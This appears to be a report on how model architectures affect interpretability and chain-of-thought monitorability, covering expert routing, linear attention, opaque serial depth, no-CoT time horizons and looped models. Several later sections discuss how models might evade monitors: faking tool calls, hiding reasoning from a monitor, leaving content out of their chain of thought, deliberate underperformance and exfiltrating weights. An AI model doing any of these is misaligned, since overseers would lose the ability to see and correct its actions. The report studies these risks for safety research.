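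Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, dispute that each expert specializes in one kind of content. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when each expert would run, then grouped each expert's features by meaning. A specialist's features would fall into one group, and 20 random features would fall into about 17. The average was about 11 in both models tested, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. One expert responded to instructions in the programming language C and also to herbs and spices.

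Such odd combinations have two plausible causes. Topics that rarely appear together can share an expert with little interference, which is superposition again at a larger scale. Developers also train the router to spread tokens evenly across experts, which pushes text on the same topic towards different experts when a batch of training text covers only a few topics.

The two groups' scores differ partly because they tested the labels differently. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive examples, so always answering "active" would score 0.67 on their scale. Lasy and colleagues used 15% active examples, where the same strategy would score 0.26. On this harder test, labels made by the earlier method scored 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE, while descriptions that listed several unrelated roles scored 0.49 and 0.60, respectively. A short label therefore seems a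 poor guide to everything an expert does. The individual neurons could still be clean, since one expert can have separate neurons for C and for spices. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a similar impression from a few attribution graphs of Qwen models with 256 and 512 experts per layer, where features appeared as combinations of a few neurons within one expert.

The chosen experts all add their outputs to the same list of numbers, so their contributions mix. Mankash and colleagues tested whether each number in this sum has a meaning that can be described. An AI judge described each number from passages where it was large, then checked on new passages whether that description fitted better than another number's. At nearly equal compute, the dense model scored 0.375 and the standard mixture-of-experts model 0.268, so the more efficient design was harder to read by this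 measure.

They also built a mixture in which each expert writes to its own number. Its readability score was 0.523, but its loss was 2.417, so it kept only about 15% of the standard mixture's improvement over the dense model. The readability scores come from one small model of each kind. A researcher who studies the neurons inside the experts doesn't need each number in the sum to be meaningful on its own.

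### Routing makes effects harder to trace

Researchers want to know what each part of a network responds to and which parts affect an answer. They can test a part's effect directly by changing its activations, running the rest of the network and checking whether the answer changes. A large model has too many parts to test them all this way, so researchers often use gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes, to estimate which tests are worth running.

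This shortcut works less well with a router. A small change in one layer can push an expert's score in a later layer just below another's, so the later layer runs a different expert. The output then changes abruptly, in a way the gradient doesn't capture.

In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced active experts with inactive ones in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, and tried to predict how far each model's preference between two answers would shift. On Qwen, a strong gradient-based method had an average error of 0.055, and using more gradient samples hardly reduced it. When they made the same edits but prevented later layers from switching experts, the error fell to 0.00025, more than 200 times lower. The edits still had 91% of their usual effect, so expert switching caused nearly all of the error.

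Correcting for the estimated switches reduced the error by about 60% on Qwen and by 22% to 47% on Gemma. It also raised the share of the five most influential expert combinations identified on Qwen from 63% to 79%. But the correction takes more compute than running the edited model, so it isn't yet a practical shortcut.

Researchers can still run direct tests, but it is harder to know which components to test. A layer that runs 8 of 256 experts can combine them in about 410 trillion ways. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this makes it harder to search for circuits, the groups of components that together produce a behaviour. Even after a successful test, a researcher has to separate the direct effect of an edit from the effect of the routing changes it caused. The computing required is already a problem in modest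 models. According to the survey, one kind of replacement model used for attribution graphs can take thousands of GPU-hours to train for a network of 9 billion weights.

### What a fixed-size memory loses

Full attention keeps a separate record of every earlier token. Each record has a *key*, which determines when it is relevant, and a *value*, which holds the information to pass on. A new token produces a *query*. The layer compares the query with every key and mixes the values according to how well their keys match it. A researcher can look up exactly how much each earlier token contributed at this step, although this doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour, partly because each position already contains information from others.

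To stop the memory and the work per token from growing with the text, linear attention replaces these records with a single matrix $S$ of fixed size. In the simplest version, which *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) sets out, each token adds its key $k_t$ and value $v_t$ to the matrix, and the query $q_t$ reads from the result:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+k_t v_t^{\top},\qquad o_t=S_t^{\top}q_t.$$

If keys and values have 128 numbers each, $S$ has 16,384 numbers however long the text is. Full attention would store 256 million numbers for a text of a million tokens. (Both figures are for one attention head, and a layer has several heads working in parallel.)

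A small example shows what this compression does. Suppose a text gives the price of cherries as 5 and the price of mangoes as 10, and that the keys are $(1,0)$ for cherries and $(0.6,\,0.8)$ for mangoes. Full attention stores the two prices separately. Linear attention adds them up:

$$S=5\,(1,0)+10\,(0.6,\,0.8)=(11,\,8).$$

A query for cherries now returns 11, and one for mangoes returns $0.6\times 11+0.8\times 8=13$. Both are wrong because the keys overlap.

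The delta rule reduces this problem by checking what the memory already returns for a key and writing only the difference. After the model has read the price of cherries, $S=(5,0)$, which returns 3 for mangoes. The correct price is 10, so the rule adds the missing 7 along the key for mangoes, which gives $S=(9.2,\,5.6)$. Mangoes now return exactly 10, but cherries return 9.2 instead of 5. Real keys are much longer and usually overlap far less, but a long text also has far more entries. Nobody can tell from 9.2 and 5.6 alone which words they came from.

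Gated delta networks also let old entries fade. *STEPQuant* (2026) gives their update as

$$S_t=D_tS_{t-1}+\beta_t k_t\left(v_t-(D_tS_{t-1})^{\top}k_t\right)^{\top},$$

where $D_t$ controls how much of the old memory survives and $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the model writes the new entry. Gated DeltaNet, which the Qwen3.5 models use, and Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses, differ in how they set $D_t$. Mamba, a well-known state-space model, has a different update but also carries a fixed-size state, and it determines from each token what to keep and what to forget.

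Models with only a fixed-size memory are poor at recalling exact details, so many developers build hybrids that retain some full attention. Qwen3.5 uses it in one layer out of four, and IBM's Granite 4.0 hybrids use it in four layers out of 40. Only these layers keep records indexed by token position, as *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) describes for Qwen3.5. For the other layers, a researcher must find out by experiment which earlier words mattered. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), for example, adapted a method that blocks the flow of information between chosen positions.

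### Which tools still work without full attention?

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, show how much researchers can still learn about a hybrid. They gave the models a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, a full-attention layer about halfway through the network looks up the answer. At the last position of the prompt, the researchers replaced the output of the three linear-attention layers just before that layer with their output from a prompt about a different key. The model then answered the other prompt's question 97% to 99% of the time.

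The linear layers determine the query, and full attention retrieves the entry that matches it. The attention pattern alone would show which entry the model read, but not how the model formed the query.

The experiment also shows that a standard test, deleting layers' output and checking accuracy, can wrongly suggest that the layers don't matter. When the researchers deleted the output of the same three layers, the model still answered every question correctly in the main version of the task. But the share of the lookup layer's attention on the right entry had fallen from 0.83 to 0.06, and later full-attention layers had recovered the answer.

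In larger Qwen3.5 models, a chain of several blocks builds the query, which makes the process harder to isolate. This is some evidence that hybrid models become harder to read as they get larger, but it comes from one model family and a very simple task.

Researchers have also tried transformer interpretability tools on models without full attention. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three of these tools on two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV. The tuned lens, which reads a model's provisional guess at the next token from its middle layers, worked much as it does in transformers. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, also worked. The researchers trained Mamba to give false answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a prompt, and probes trained only on prompts with "Alice" could still recover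 the correct answers.

The third tool, steering, adds a direction to the activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. Its effects were weaker. The largest change in probability was 0.15 in Mamba, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size, and several behaviours hardly changed in either. The researchers could also steer the models by directly editing the fixed-size state, which was a new place to intervene. These models had at most 7 billion weights and are now old.

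Sparse autoencoders may carry over as well. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) found that nearly all the features in a small Mamba model had a counterpart in Pythia, a family of transformers. The exceptions were features for document structure, such as formatting and the boundaries between texts. But the dictionary for Pythia was almost three times as large, which makes matches easier to find, so this result may overstate the overlap.

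According to *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), interpretability research has led to few practical improvements in state-space models, even though researchers have many effective ways to steer transformers. Barez and colleagues list more basic unknowns: how recurrent states store and update information, whether they use superposition, and how to follow an effect through a long series of updates.

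### Which designs have evidence against them?

The evidence of both benefit and harm to readability is strongest for mixtures of experts. Several studies found cleaner neurons in them than in dense models. However, routing disrupts the usual methods for tracing effects, and in one small comparison the experts' combined output was harder to describe. I think the output problem matters less, because researchers can read the neurons instead. The tracing problem is more serious for anyone who wants to explain a particular decision, and it applies to the large models in current use.

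Delta networks and state-space models are known to lose the record of which earlier tokens a layer used. Hybrids keep this record in some of their layers, and most of the tools researchers have tried still work to some extent. The larger worry about these designs is about written reasoning. Redwood Research calls Kimi K3 "somewhat concerning" because its delta attention lets it take more steps in sequence without writing anything down. Redwood based this judgement on the architecture, not on a test of how well anyone can monitor the model.

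Sparse and compressed attention have had the least study. Sparse attention keeps a separate record for each token but uses only some of them. In Google's Gemma 3 1B, for instance, 22 of the 26 layers attend no further back than 512 tokens. If anything, this should make a layer easier to read, because it could have used fewer tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) offers some support, reporting that far fewer attention heads were needed to explain 90% of a model's behaviour on a copying task when its attention was sparser. But the model's developers chose the sparsity to make it readable, and sparsity chosen for speed might not have the same effect. Compressed attention saves memory by shortening each record or by merging the records of several tokens into one. With merged records, a researcher could see which group of tokens a layer had used but not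 which token in the group had mattered.

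## How much can a model work out without writing it down?

Every transformer can take some steps without writing them down, like those that worried Redwood Research in Kimi K3. Researchers measure how many by counting the operations that a design allows between one written token and the next. They test what a model can do with those steps by giving it problems and forbidding it to write any working. The operation count in open models has grown slowly for years, but in 2026 the problems that the best model could solve without writing became several times harder.

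### Counting steps instead of layers

An ordinary transformer has to write something down when a task needs more sequential steps than its layers can perform. To find the manager of the manager of Ann's manager, for instance, it has to look up three names in order. A wider network doesn't help much with this kind of task, because each step depends on the one before it.

Layers are a loose unit for measuring such chains. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) ask whether a normalisation step should count as its own layer, and whether attention should count for more than a simple linear layer. They use a stricter measure from complexity theory, circuit depth. Any network can be rewritten as a circuit of simple gates, each of which either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function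 such as a ReLU to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates that run in parallel don't add to the depth, so it measures only the work that has to happen in order.

Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, with four pairs added at once, then two pairs, then one. In general, adding $n$ numbers takes $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, a multiplication and a ReLU. The second takes 4: a multiplication, two rounds of addition to sum four numbers, and a ReLU. The output takes 3, a multiplication and two rounds of addition. The depth is therefore at most 9.

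For a network that computes a function $f$, the formal definition is

$$\text{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\;\max_{P \text{ in } C}\;\text{length}(P),$$

where $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes $f$, and $P$ is any path through it. ("Reasonable" means polynomial in the number of weights, which rules out a gigantic table listing the answer to every possible input.) To get the *opaque* serial depth, one marks the points in the computation that people can read, such as written tokens, and takes the greatest depth needed to get from earlier readable points to the next one. Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a real network is hopeless in practice, so all the published numbers are upper bounds.

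For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds are 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion weights, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many weights as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high.

Other designs can differ from this much more than Gemma models differ from each other. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the number of activations per token, $T$ is the length of the text in tokens, and $n$ is the number of reasoning steps. The table leaves out constant factors.

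| Design | Opaque serial depth grows as |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | $L(\log T+\log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | $(L+T)\log D$ |
| Reasoning in activations, with no text | $n\,L(\log T+\log D)$ |
| Lasting memory that stores activations | no limit |

In an ordinary transformer, the longest chain of steps the model can compute without writing anything down grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. If a model reasons in activations instead of text, every reasoning step adds another full pass through the network to that chain. If it also has a memory that people can't read, each stored item may build on earlier ones, so the chain can keep growing from one conversation to the next.

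Mixtures of experts, a popular way to save compute, probably leave a model with less room for unwritten reasoning, by contrast, than a dense model of similar strength, because developers add experts side by side, where the new weights create no new steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that computes a rougher bound automatically. It gave 4,096 steps for a mixture of experts with 91 billion weights, of which 11 billion are active, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Part of that difference comes from the settings they chose for the mixture, which had only 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens.

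### Which outputs count as readable?

All these numbers depend on which points one marks as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that partly to judgement. Redwood Research proposed a more definite test in September 2026, and Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the current version. A model's intermediate outputs count as readable under three conditions:

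- The model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- Its developer has not added outputs that have no human meaning.
- Its developer has not modified it to treat the tokens as some other kind of data.

Sheffield and colleagues also state explicitly that training must not send gradients backwards through the outputs, though they think these conditions already imply this. Such gradients would adjust the outputs to suit the next pass through the network, regardless of whether a human could understand them.

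A model fails this test if it feeds its final activations straight back into its first layer, blends the numbers for several likely words into one input, or uses a vocabulary of newly invented tokens, even if it still picks one token at a time. Without the third condition, a developer could pass the test by placing a natural language autoencoder between passes to turn the activations into paragraphs of English and then back into activations. If the reconstruction were nearly perfect, the English would only be a way to store the activations, whatever it seemed to mean.

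For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula:

$$\text{depth}\approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil\log_2 D\rceil+\lceil\log_2 T\rceil+17\bigr).$$

The logarithms reflect the long sums in each layer, most of them over the activations and one over the earlier tokens. Take a model with 60 layers, 8,192 activations per token and a text of 131,072 tokens. Since $8{,}192=2^{13}$ and $131{,}072=2^{17}$, each layer takes $4\times13+17+17=86$ steps, and the whole pass takes $60\times86=5{,}160$. The result then depends on what happens between passes:

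| How the model works | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| One pass per written token | 5,160 |
| All layers run twice per token | 10,320 |
| 1,000 reasoning steps in activations | 5,160,000 |
| 1,000 written tokens of reasoning | 5,160 |

The last two models go through equally long chains of computation, but only one chain passes through readable text on the way. An agent's depth likewise stays at 5,160 when its summaries of earlier work, its memories and its messages to other agents are written in text. Memories or messages made of activations would join the passes into one long opaque chain.

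Making a conventional model wider or giving it longer text barely increases the number of steps it can work through without writing anything down. Doubling this model's width would add 4 steps per layer, or 240 in total, and doubling the length of the text would add 60. Only adding or repeating layers makes much difference, and developers have added layers slowly. Redwood found no open model with a written chain of thought above 17,000 steps, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. It estimates that running a model's layers twice adds as much depth as years of ordinary growth.

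(Redwood's numbers can't be compared with those for Gemma above. Redwood's gates can apply any function to two numbers in one step, so its counts come out lower. For Gemma 3 1B, with 26 layers, the formula gives about 2,000 steps instead of 4,490.)

### Why delta networks add less than they seem to

Mamba and delta networks pass a fixed-size state from token to token, and the state never becomes text. Redwood Research points out that these networks can also be computed in parallel, with the same result and far fewer steps in sequence, so their opaque chain is much shorter than the document. For recurrent networks in general, the chain is as long as the document, which is why $T$ appears without a logarithm in the table of designs.

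A simplified version shows why. Suppose that each token updates a state $s$ by the rule $s_t=a_t s_{t-1}+b_t$, where $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the token but not on the state. Two updates in a row give

$$s_2=a_2a_1\,s_0+(a_2b_1+b_2),$$

which is a single update of the same form. A computer can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, all at once, then merge the merged pairs, and so on. For 131,072 tokens this takes 17 rounds, not 131,072. In a delta network $a_t$ is a matrix, and multiplying matrices takes several steps itself, so the extra depth is larger than in Mamba but still moderate. The trick works because the state enters each update only through multiplication and addition. If the network put the state through something like a ReLU at every token, the updates would no longer merge so neatly.

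DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has an unusually high depth for its number of layers, but Redwood attributes this to its own definition of depth, which counts every step equally. The extra steps come from long sequences of very small operations that do little computing.

### What a low number leaves open

A model can have a low depth and still be hard to read. If its chain of thought turns into gibberish during training, its depth stays the same because the tokens began as ordinary language. Redwood defined depth this way so that a developer can calculate it before training, from the design and training plan alone. Redwood also considered requiring the text to stay legible, but weakly opposes this because companies might then train the chain of thought to look like clean English, which could make it a less accurate account of the model's reasoning.

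Depth also stays the same when a developer trains a model to do in one pass what it used to write out in several steps, although its written reasoning gets shorter. Some text-diffusion models, which write a whole draft at once and revise it over several passes, count as having low depth because each draft is made of ordinary tokens. Redwood suspects such drafts would be harder to follow than reasoning written one word at a time.

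The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving raises a more basic objection, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Irving asked experts on circuit complexity how useful a limit on depth is, and their shared view so far is that it has to be very low to rule out much. Irving calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". (The post takes this to mean hundreds of layers, since existing models already take far more than a hundred individual steps.) Fabien Roger had proposed a much looser limit, under which a model still reasons mainly in text if no chain of more than 100,000 operations bypasses the text. By Roger's count, one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so the limit would allow the model 250 passes in a row without writing any text.

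Complexity theory does suggest some limits, though. If widely believed conjectures are true, very shallow circuits can't solve certain problems, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues note include a general form of planning. But these results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so we can't use them to determine whether a particular plan to copy a model's weights out of a company would fit into 5,160 steps. Irving therefore seems right that present depths guarantee very little. The measure is still useful for comparing designs, since a jump from 5,160 to 5.16 million is large enough to matter under any reasonable way of counting.

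The practical risk depends on how much hidden reasoning a model would need to do harm. Redwood Research expects the most serious plans, such as secretly starting an unauthorised copy of a model, to take too many steps for present models to work out without writing them down. The post on Astra's architecture is less reassuring. Its author lowered their estimate of the hidden reasoning needed after the Hugging Face attack, because an agent only has to work out how to fake its tool calls in its head, not a whole escape. It can then do more of its thinking where the monitor doesn't look. The author guesses that twice GPT-4's depth is too little to devise a robust way of faking tool calls, but that 10 or 20 times might be enough.

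### Testing models that aren't allowed to take notes

A more direct approach is to make a model answer at once and see what it gets right. Gould and colleagues did this in *Think Fast*, a paper of June 2026, and expressed the results as time horizons. They collected tasks for which they could estimate how long a person would need, then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\log t+b)}},$$

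where $t$ is the human time and $a$ is negative, so success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The no-CoT time horizon is the value of $t$ at which the curve passes 50%. For GPT-5.5 it was 3.0 minutes, with a very wide confidence interval, from under a minute to about an hour.

Gould and colleagues also studied how the horizon changes with depth in open models. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that a doubled horizon was associated with about 1.3 times as many layers. On that estimate, a model with 60 layers would need 78 to solve tasks twice as long, and 120 layers would multiply the horizon by about six. This supports Irving's point that modest differences in depth can matter. But the post's author, who worked on the study, has little confidence in the exact number and warns of several confounders. Deeper models usually also have more weights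 and more training. The author also expects running the same layers again to help less than adding new ones.

From data up to April 2026, Gould and colleagues' median forecast was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra that September. Within days, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reported results for Astra on 37 of the study's benchmarks. The prompt told Astra to give its answer as the very first token, and it used no hidden reasoning tokens. These are some of the scores:

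| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number-grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The lookup chains are the clearest test of serial reasoning, because each lookup needs the result of the previous one. Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten lookups. GPT-5.5 had a different prompt, but that is unlikely to explain differences of this size between the models.

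Turning the scores into a single horizon was much harder, because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks and the collection has too few long tasks to show where it would start to fail. The standard fit gave 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every one, they got 19 minutes, with a range of about 8 minutes to an hour. When they instead left out the benchmarks on which Astra's results hardly varied, they got 9 minutes, which is probably too low because those benchmarks contain the tasks that Astra does best. They judge the horizon to be 15 to 40 minutes.

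A reader objected that nothing in the data justifies the imaginary failures. The researchers answered that Astra still fails at some short puzzles, so it would surely fail at tasks that take days. That is sensible, but the headline range still depends heavily on an assumption. The range is also for a success rate of only 50%. For 80% success, the horizon was about a minute and a half with the imaginary benchmarks included.

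An average also hides how uneven the ability is. When fitted separately by task type, Astra's horizon was around 15 to 30 seconds for KenKen and 15 to 25 minutes for competition mathematics. A task may take a person a long time because it needs many steps in order, a wide search, or knowledge that few people have. A network can do some of these things in parallel. So a horizon of 20 minutes doesn't mean that a model can silently do whatever a person could plan in 20 minutes.

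The same tests show that unwritten reasoning doesn't depend on depth alone. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of the prompt raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by 12 percentage points. These filler tokens contain no information about the problem, and they hardly lengthen the chain of steps, because the network processes the whole prompt in parallel. They presumably help by giving it more positions at which to compute. (They didn't help everywhere. Ten filler tokens lowered the score on one test of strategic reasoning by 14 points.)

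Redwood wants depth tracked alongside direct tests, partly because the tests have problems. Nobody can run them until the model exists, and a model told to answer immediately may perform below its ability, whether deliberately or not. Fine-tuning it to answer without writing out its reasoning can bring out more of its ability, but may also teach it new skills.

### The AI Security Institute's results

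The British institute has measured the same ability with mathematics alone. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings of December 2026, Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models the institute had tested before, the limit was at most about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems are, not of how long the models took.

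Competition problems circulate online with their solutions, so a model may have seen some of them, or close variants, during training. If it recalled answers instead of working them out, 40 minutes would be an overestimate. The institute also assessed Astra's monitorability for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* cites an earlier estimate from the institute of 30 minutes, also for mathematics only. Even the lower figure is five times the previous limit. It also falls within the range from the broader set of tasks, which is some evidence that the jump is real. However, both sets include competition mathematics, so recalled answers could have inflated both estimates.

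The institute tested how well models work without a chain of thought, and whether they can leave certain content out of one when told to. Recent models were better at this second task than earlier ones, but they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gives no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. When a monitor could see only their actions, recent models also got past it more often than earlier ones. In some respects, monitorability is weakening faster than Taylor and colleagues had expected.

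These results don't show how much of Astra's improvement came from extra steps and how much from better use of the steps it had. Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief scientist has said Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If Gould and colleagues' rough estimate applied to Astra, doubling its depth could lengthen its horizon about sixfold, close to the jump the institute measured. But OpenAI found that better pretraining can also help a model solve more without writing out its reasoning.

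## Do models that reason without words perform better?

Developers would have a strong reason to lengthen a model's hidden chain of steps if this gave better answers for the same compute. In theory it should, because a single written token carries very little information from one step to the next. The measured gains so far are modest and come mostly from small models. On mathematics, models that reason without words have at best roughly matched models that reason in writing, and the designs with the best results for the same compute still write ordinary text.

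### How much fits through one token?

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most $\log_2 200{,}000\approx 17.6$ bits, and most tokens carry less because the text before them makes them easy to guess. In a model with 8,192 activations per token, stored at 16 bits each, the activations behind that choice occupy $8{,}192\times16=131{,}072$ bits, about 7,400 times that maximum.

However, a transformer keeps some of the work it doesn't write down. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out that later tokens can still use this work through attention, but only in higher layers. If a model with 60 layers works something out at layer 50, later tokens can use the result only from layer 51 upwards, which leaves ten layers for further work on it. Attention can't reach the final layer's output at all. To use a result from layer 1 onwards, the model has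 to write it down or work it out again.

The usable gap is therefore much smaller than 7,400 to 1. The 131,072-bit figure also measures storage rather than content, because the last digits of each activation are mostly rounding noise and many slightly different sets of activations lead to the same next words. Experiments are needed to find out how many of those bits would help with the next step.

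### Replacing written steps with vectors

The best-known early experiment is COCONUT, short for "chain of continuous thought". Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tested it on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. After reading a question, the model feeds its final activations back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. It does this a fixed number of times, then answers in text.

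The model first learned from ordinary written solutions. In the next stage, one or two vectors replaced the first written step. Later stages replaced the first two steps, then the first three, until no written steps remained. Training scored the model only on the remaining text, so the vectors did not have to encode the sentences they replaced.

Hao and colleagues tested the result on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require finding a path through a web of invented categories:

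| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| COCONUT | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same gradual training, but no vectors | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| COCONUT without the gradual training | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On the word problems, the vectors clearly helped, and the model generated about 8 tokens per problem instead of 25, but written reasoning was still more accurate. On the puzzles, a model that went through the same training with no vectors did almost as well (third row), so nearly all of the 20-point gain came from gradually removing the written steps.

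Hao and colleagues explain the puzzle result differently. They think a vector can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model can search many paths in parallel, while a written chain must follow one. In one example, the model first gave its highest score, 0.33, to one branch, then gave 0.87 to a step on another. COCONUT may well work this way, but the model without vectors evidently didn't need parallel search.

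### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer does extra computation before each token by sending the activations through the same layers several times. It then outputs the token in the usual way. A layer that runs four times is stored only once, which saves memory, but each run takes as much arithmetic as a new layer would.

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion weights. It has two layers at the start, four in the middle that repeat, and two at the end. With 32 repeats, the activations pass through $2+32\times4+2=132$ layers, although only eight are distinct. The researchers varied the number of repeats randomly around 32 during training so that users could choose it later.

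Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin that ran the middle layers only once. After 180 billion tokens, Huginn solved 10.2% of the GSM8K problems and the twin 2.2%. The two had the same data and the same number of weights, but the twin used a small fraction of the compute. The experiment therefore can't show whether looping beats spending that compute on a bigger model, and the finished Huginn gives little reason to think so. Its training took nearly as much arithmetic as a model with 32 billion weights would need, and it was roughly as good as OLMo-7B, an ordinary model with 7 billion. (This was a single run on an untested mixture of data, so a more careful one might do better.)

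The loops also did not make written reasoning unnecessary. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested Huginn on GSM8K questions without letting it write its steps. Even with more loops, it was far less accurate than when it wrote them. The researchers found little sign of step-by-step reasoning inside the loops, though they don't rule it out.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Ouro, which did much better. Ouro comes in versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, runs its whole stack of layers four times, and trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller version scored about as well as Qwen3-4B on most tests, and on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, it got 82.4% against 59.6%. It is hard to say how much of this is due to looping. With four loops, the smaller version does roughly as much arithmetic per token as a 5.6-billion-weight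 model, so comparing by number of weights favors Ouro. But Qwen3-4B trained on 36 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many, and the two models learned from different data.

In a more controlled experiment, Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models stored about the same amount of knowledge, roughly 2 bits per weight, but the looped ones were much better at combining facts. This makes sense because using one fact to find another takes several steps in order.

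### What looping buys at equal cost

Looped models usually outperform ordinary models with the same number of weights. *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites Parcae, a looped model with 770 million weights that matched an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion, trained on the same data. *LoopMTP* (2026) reports average gains of up to 8.1% over an ordinary model of the same size. On reasoning, a looped model can also perform comparably to a model that has as many distinct layers as the looped one has layer runs. On the simple reasoning tasks in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), adding loops gave 1.19 times the benefit of adding new layers.

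Looping saves less memory than the number of weights suggests. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), standard software keeps separate attention records for every loop, so four loops need four times the space for these records, and the delay before each token also grows. Geiping and colleagues reduced the space needed by letting later loops overwrite the records of earlier ones, keeping only four sets, and Huginn's score on a chat benchmark didn't fall.

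Comparing models at equal compute is the harder test, and it matters more to a developer of frontier models. Researchers have usually found that a developer with $N$ times the compute should build a model with $N$ times the weights rather than loop a smaller one $N$ times. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this but claims that its own model, Loopie, is an exception.

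Loopie is a mixture of experts with 20 billion weights, 2 billion of them active. It runs each layer twice before moving to the next. Gao and colleagues compared it to an ordinary mixture of experts with 30 billion weights, 3 billion of them active, modelled on Qwen3. Both trained on 800 billion tokens, and each training step took the same time. Loopie was behind at first, overtook the larger model after about 600 billion tokens, and stayed ahead on the average of eight benchmarks. Looped models also did better in four similar comparisons at smaller sizes.

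However, the two models match in training time, not in arithmetic. The developers estimate that Loopie's layers do 1.42 times as much arithmetic per token as the larger model's. Loopie trains as quickly because it has fewer stored layers, which cuts activation memory during training to about 0.63 of the larger model's. Each chip can then process twice as many texts at once, which uses the hardware more efficiently. A developer that rents chips by the hour will care more about time than operations, so matching on time is a fair way to compare training costs. But the memory saving makes up for the extra arithmetic only in training. Loopie still has to do that arithmetic when it answers users, so it may cost more to run.

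### Why two loops instead of thirty-two?

Later looped models have used far fewer loops:

| Model | Weights | Loops | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 32 on average | 0.8 trillion |
| Ouro | 1.4 or 2.6 billion | 4 (8 at first) | 7.7 trillion |
| Loopie | 20 billion, 2 billion active | 2 | 3.5 trillion |

The later projects likely used fewer loops because they trained for longer and aimed to compete with ordinary models, so each loop had to improve the model enough to justify the extra compute. A second loop nearly doubles the compute needed to train the repeated layers, and 32 loops leave little for more weights or data. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Ouro is smaller than Huginn.

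The benefit also levels off. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a looped model by the size of the ordinary model it is worth. For $R$ loops this effective size is

$$N_{\text{eff}}(R)=N+\kappa_1 N_{\text{loop}}\left(1-e^{-(R-1)/\kappa_2}\right),$$

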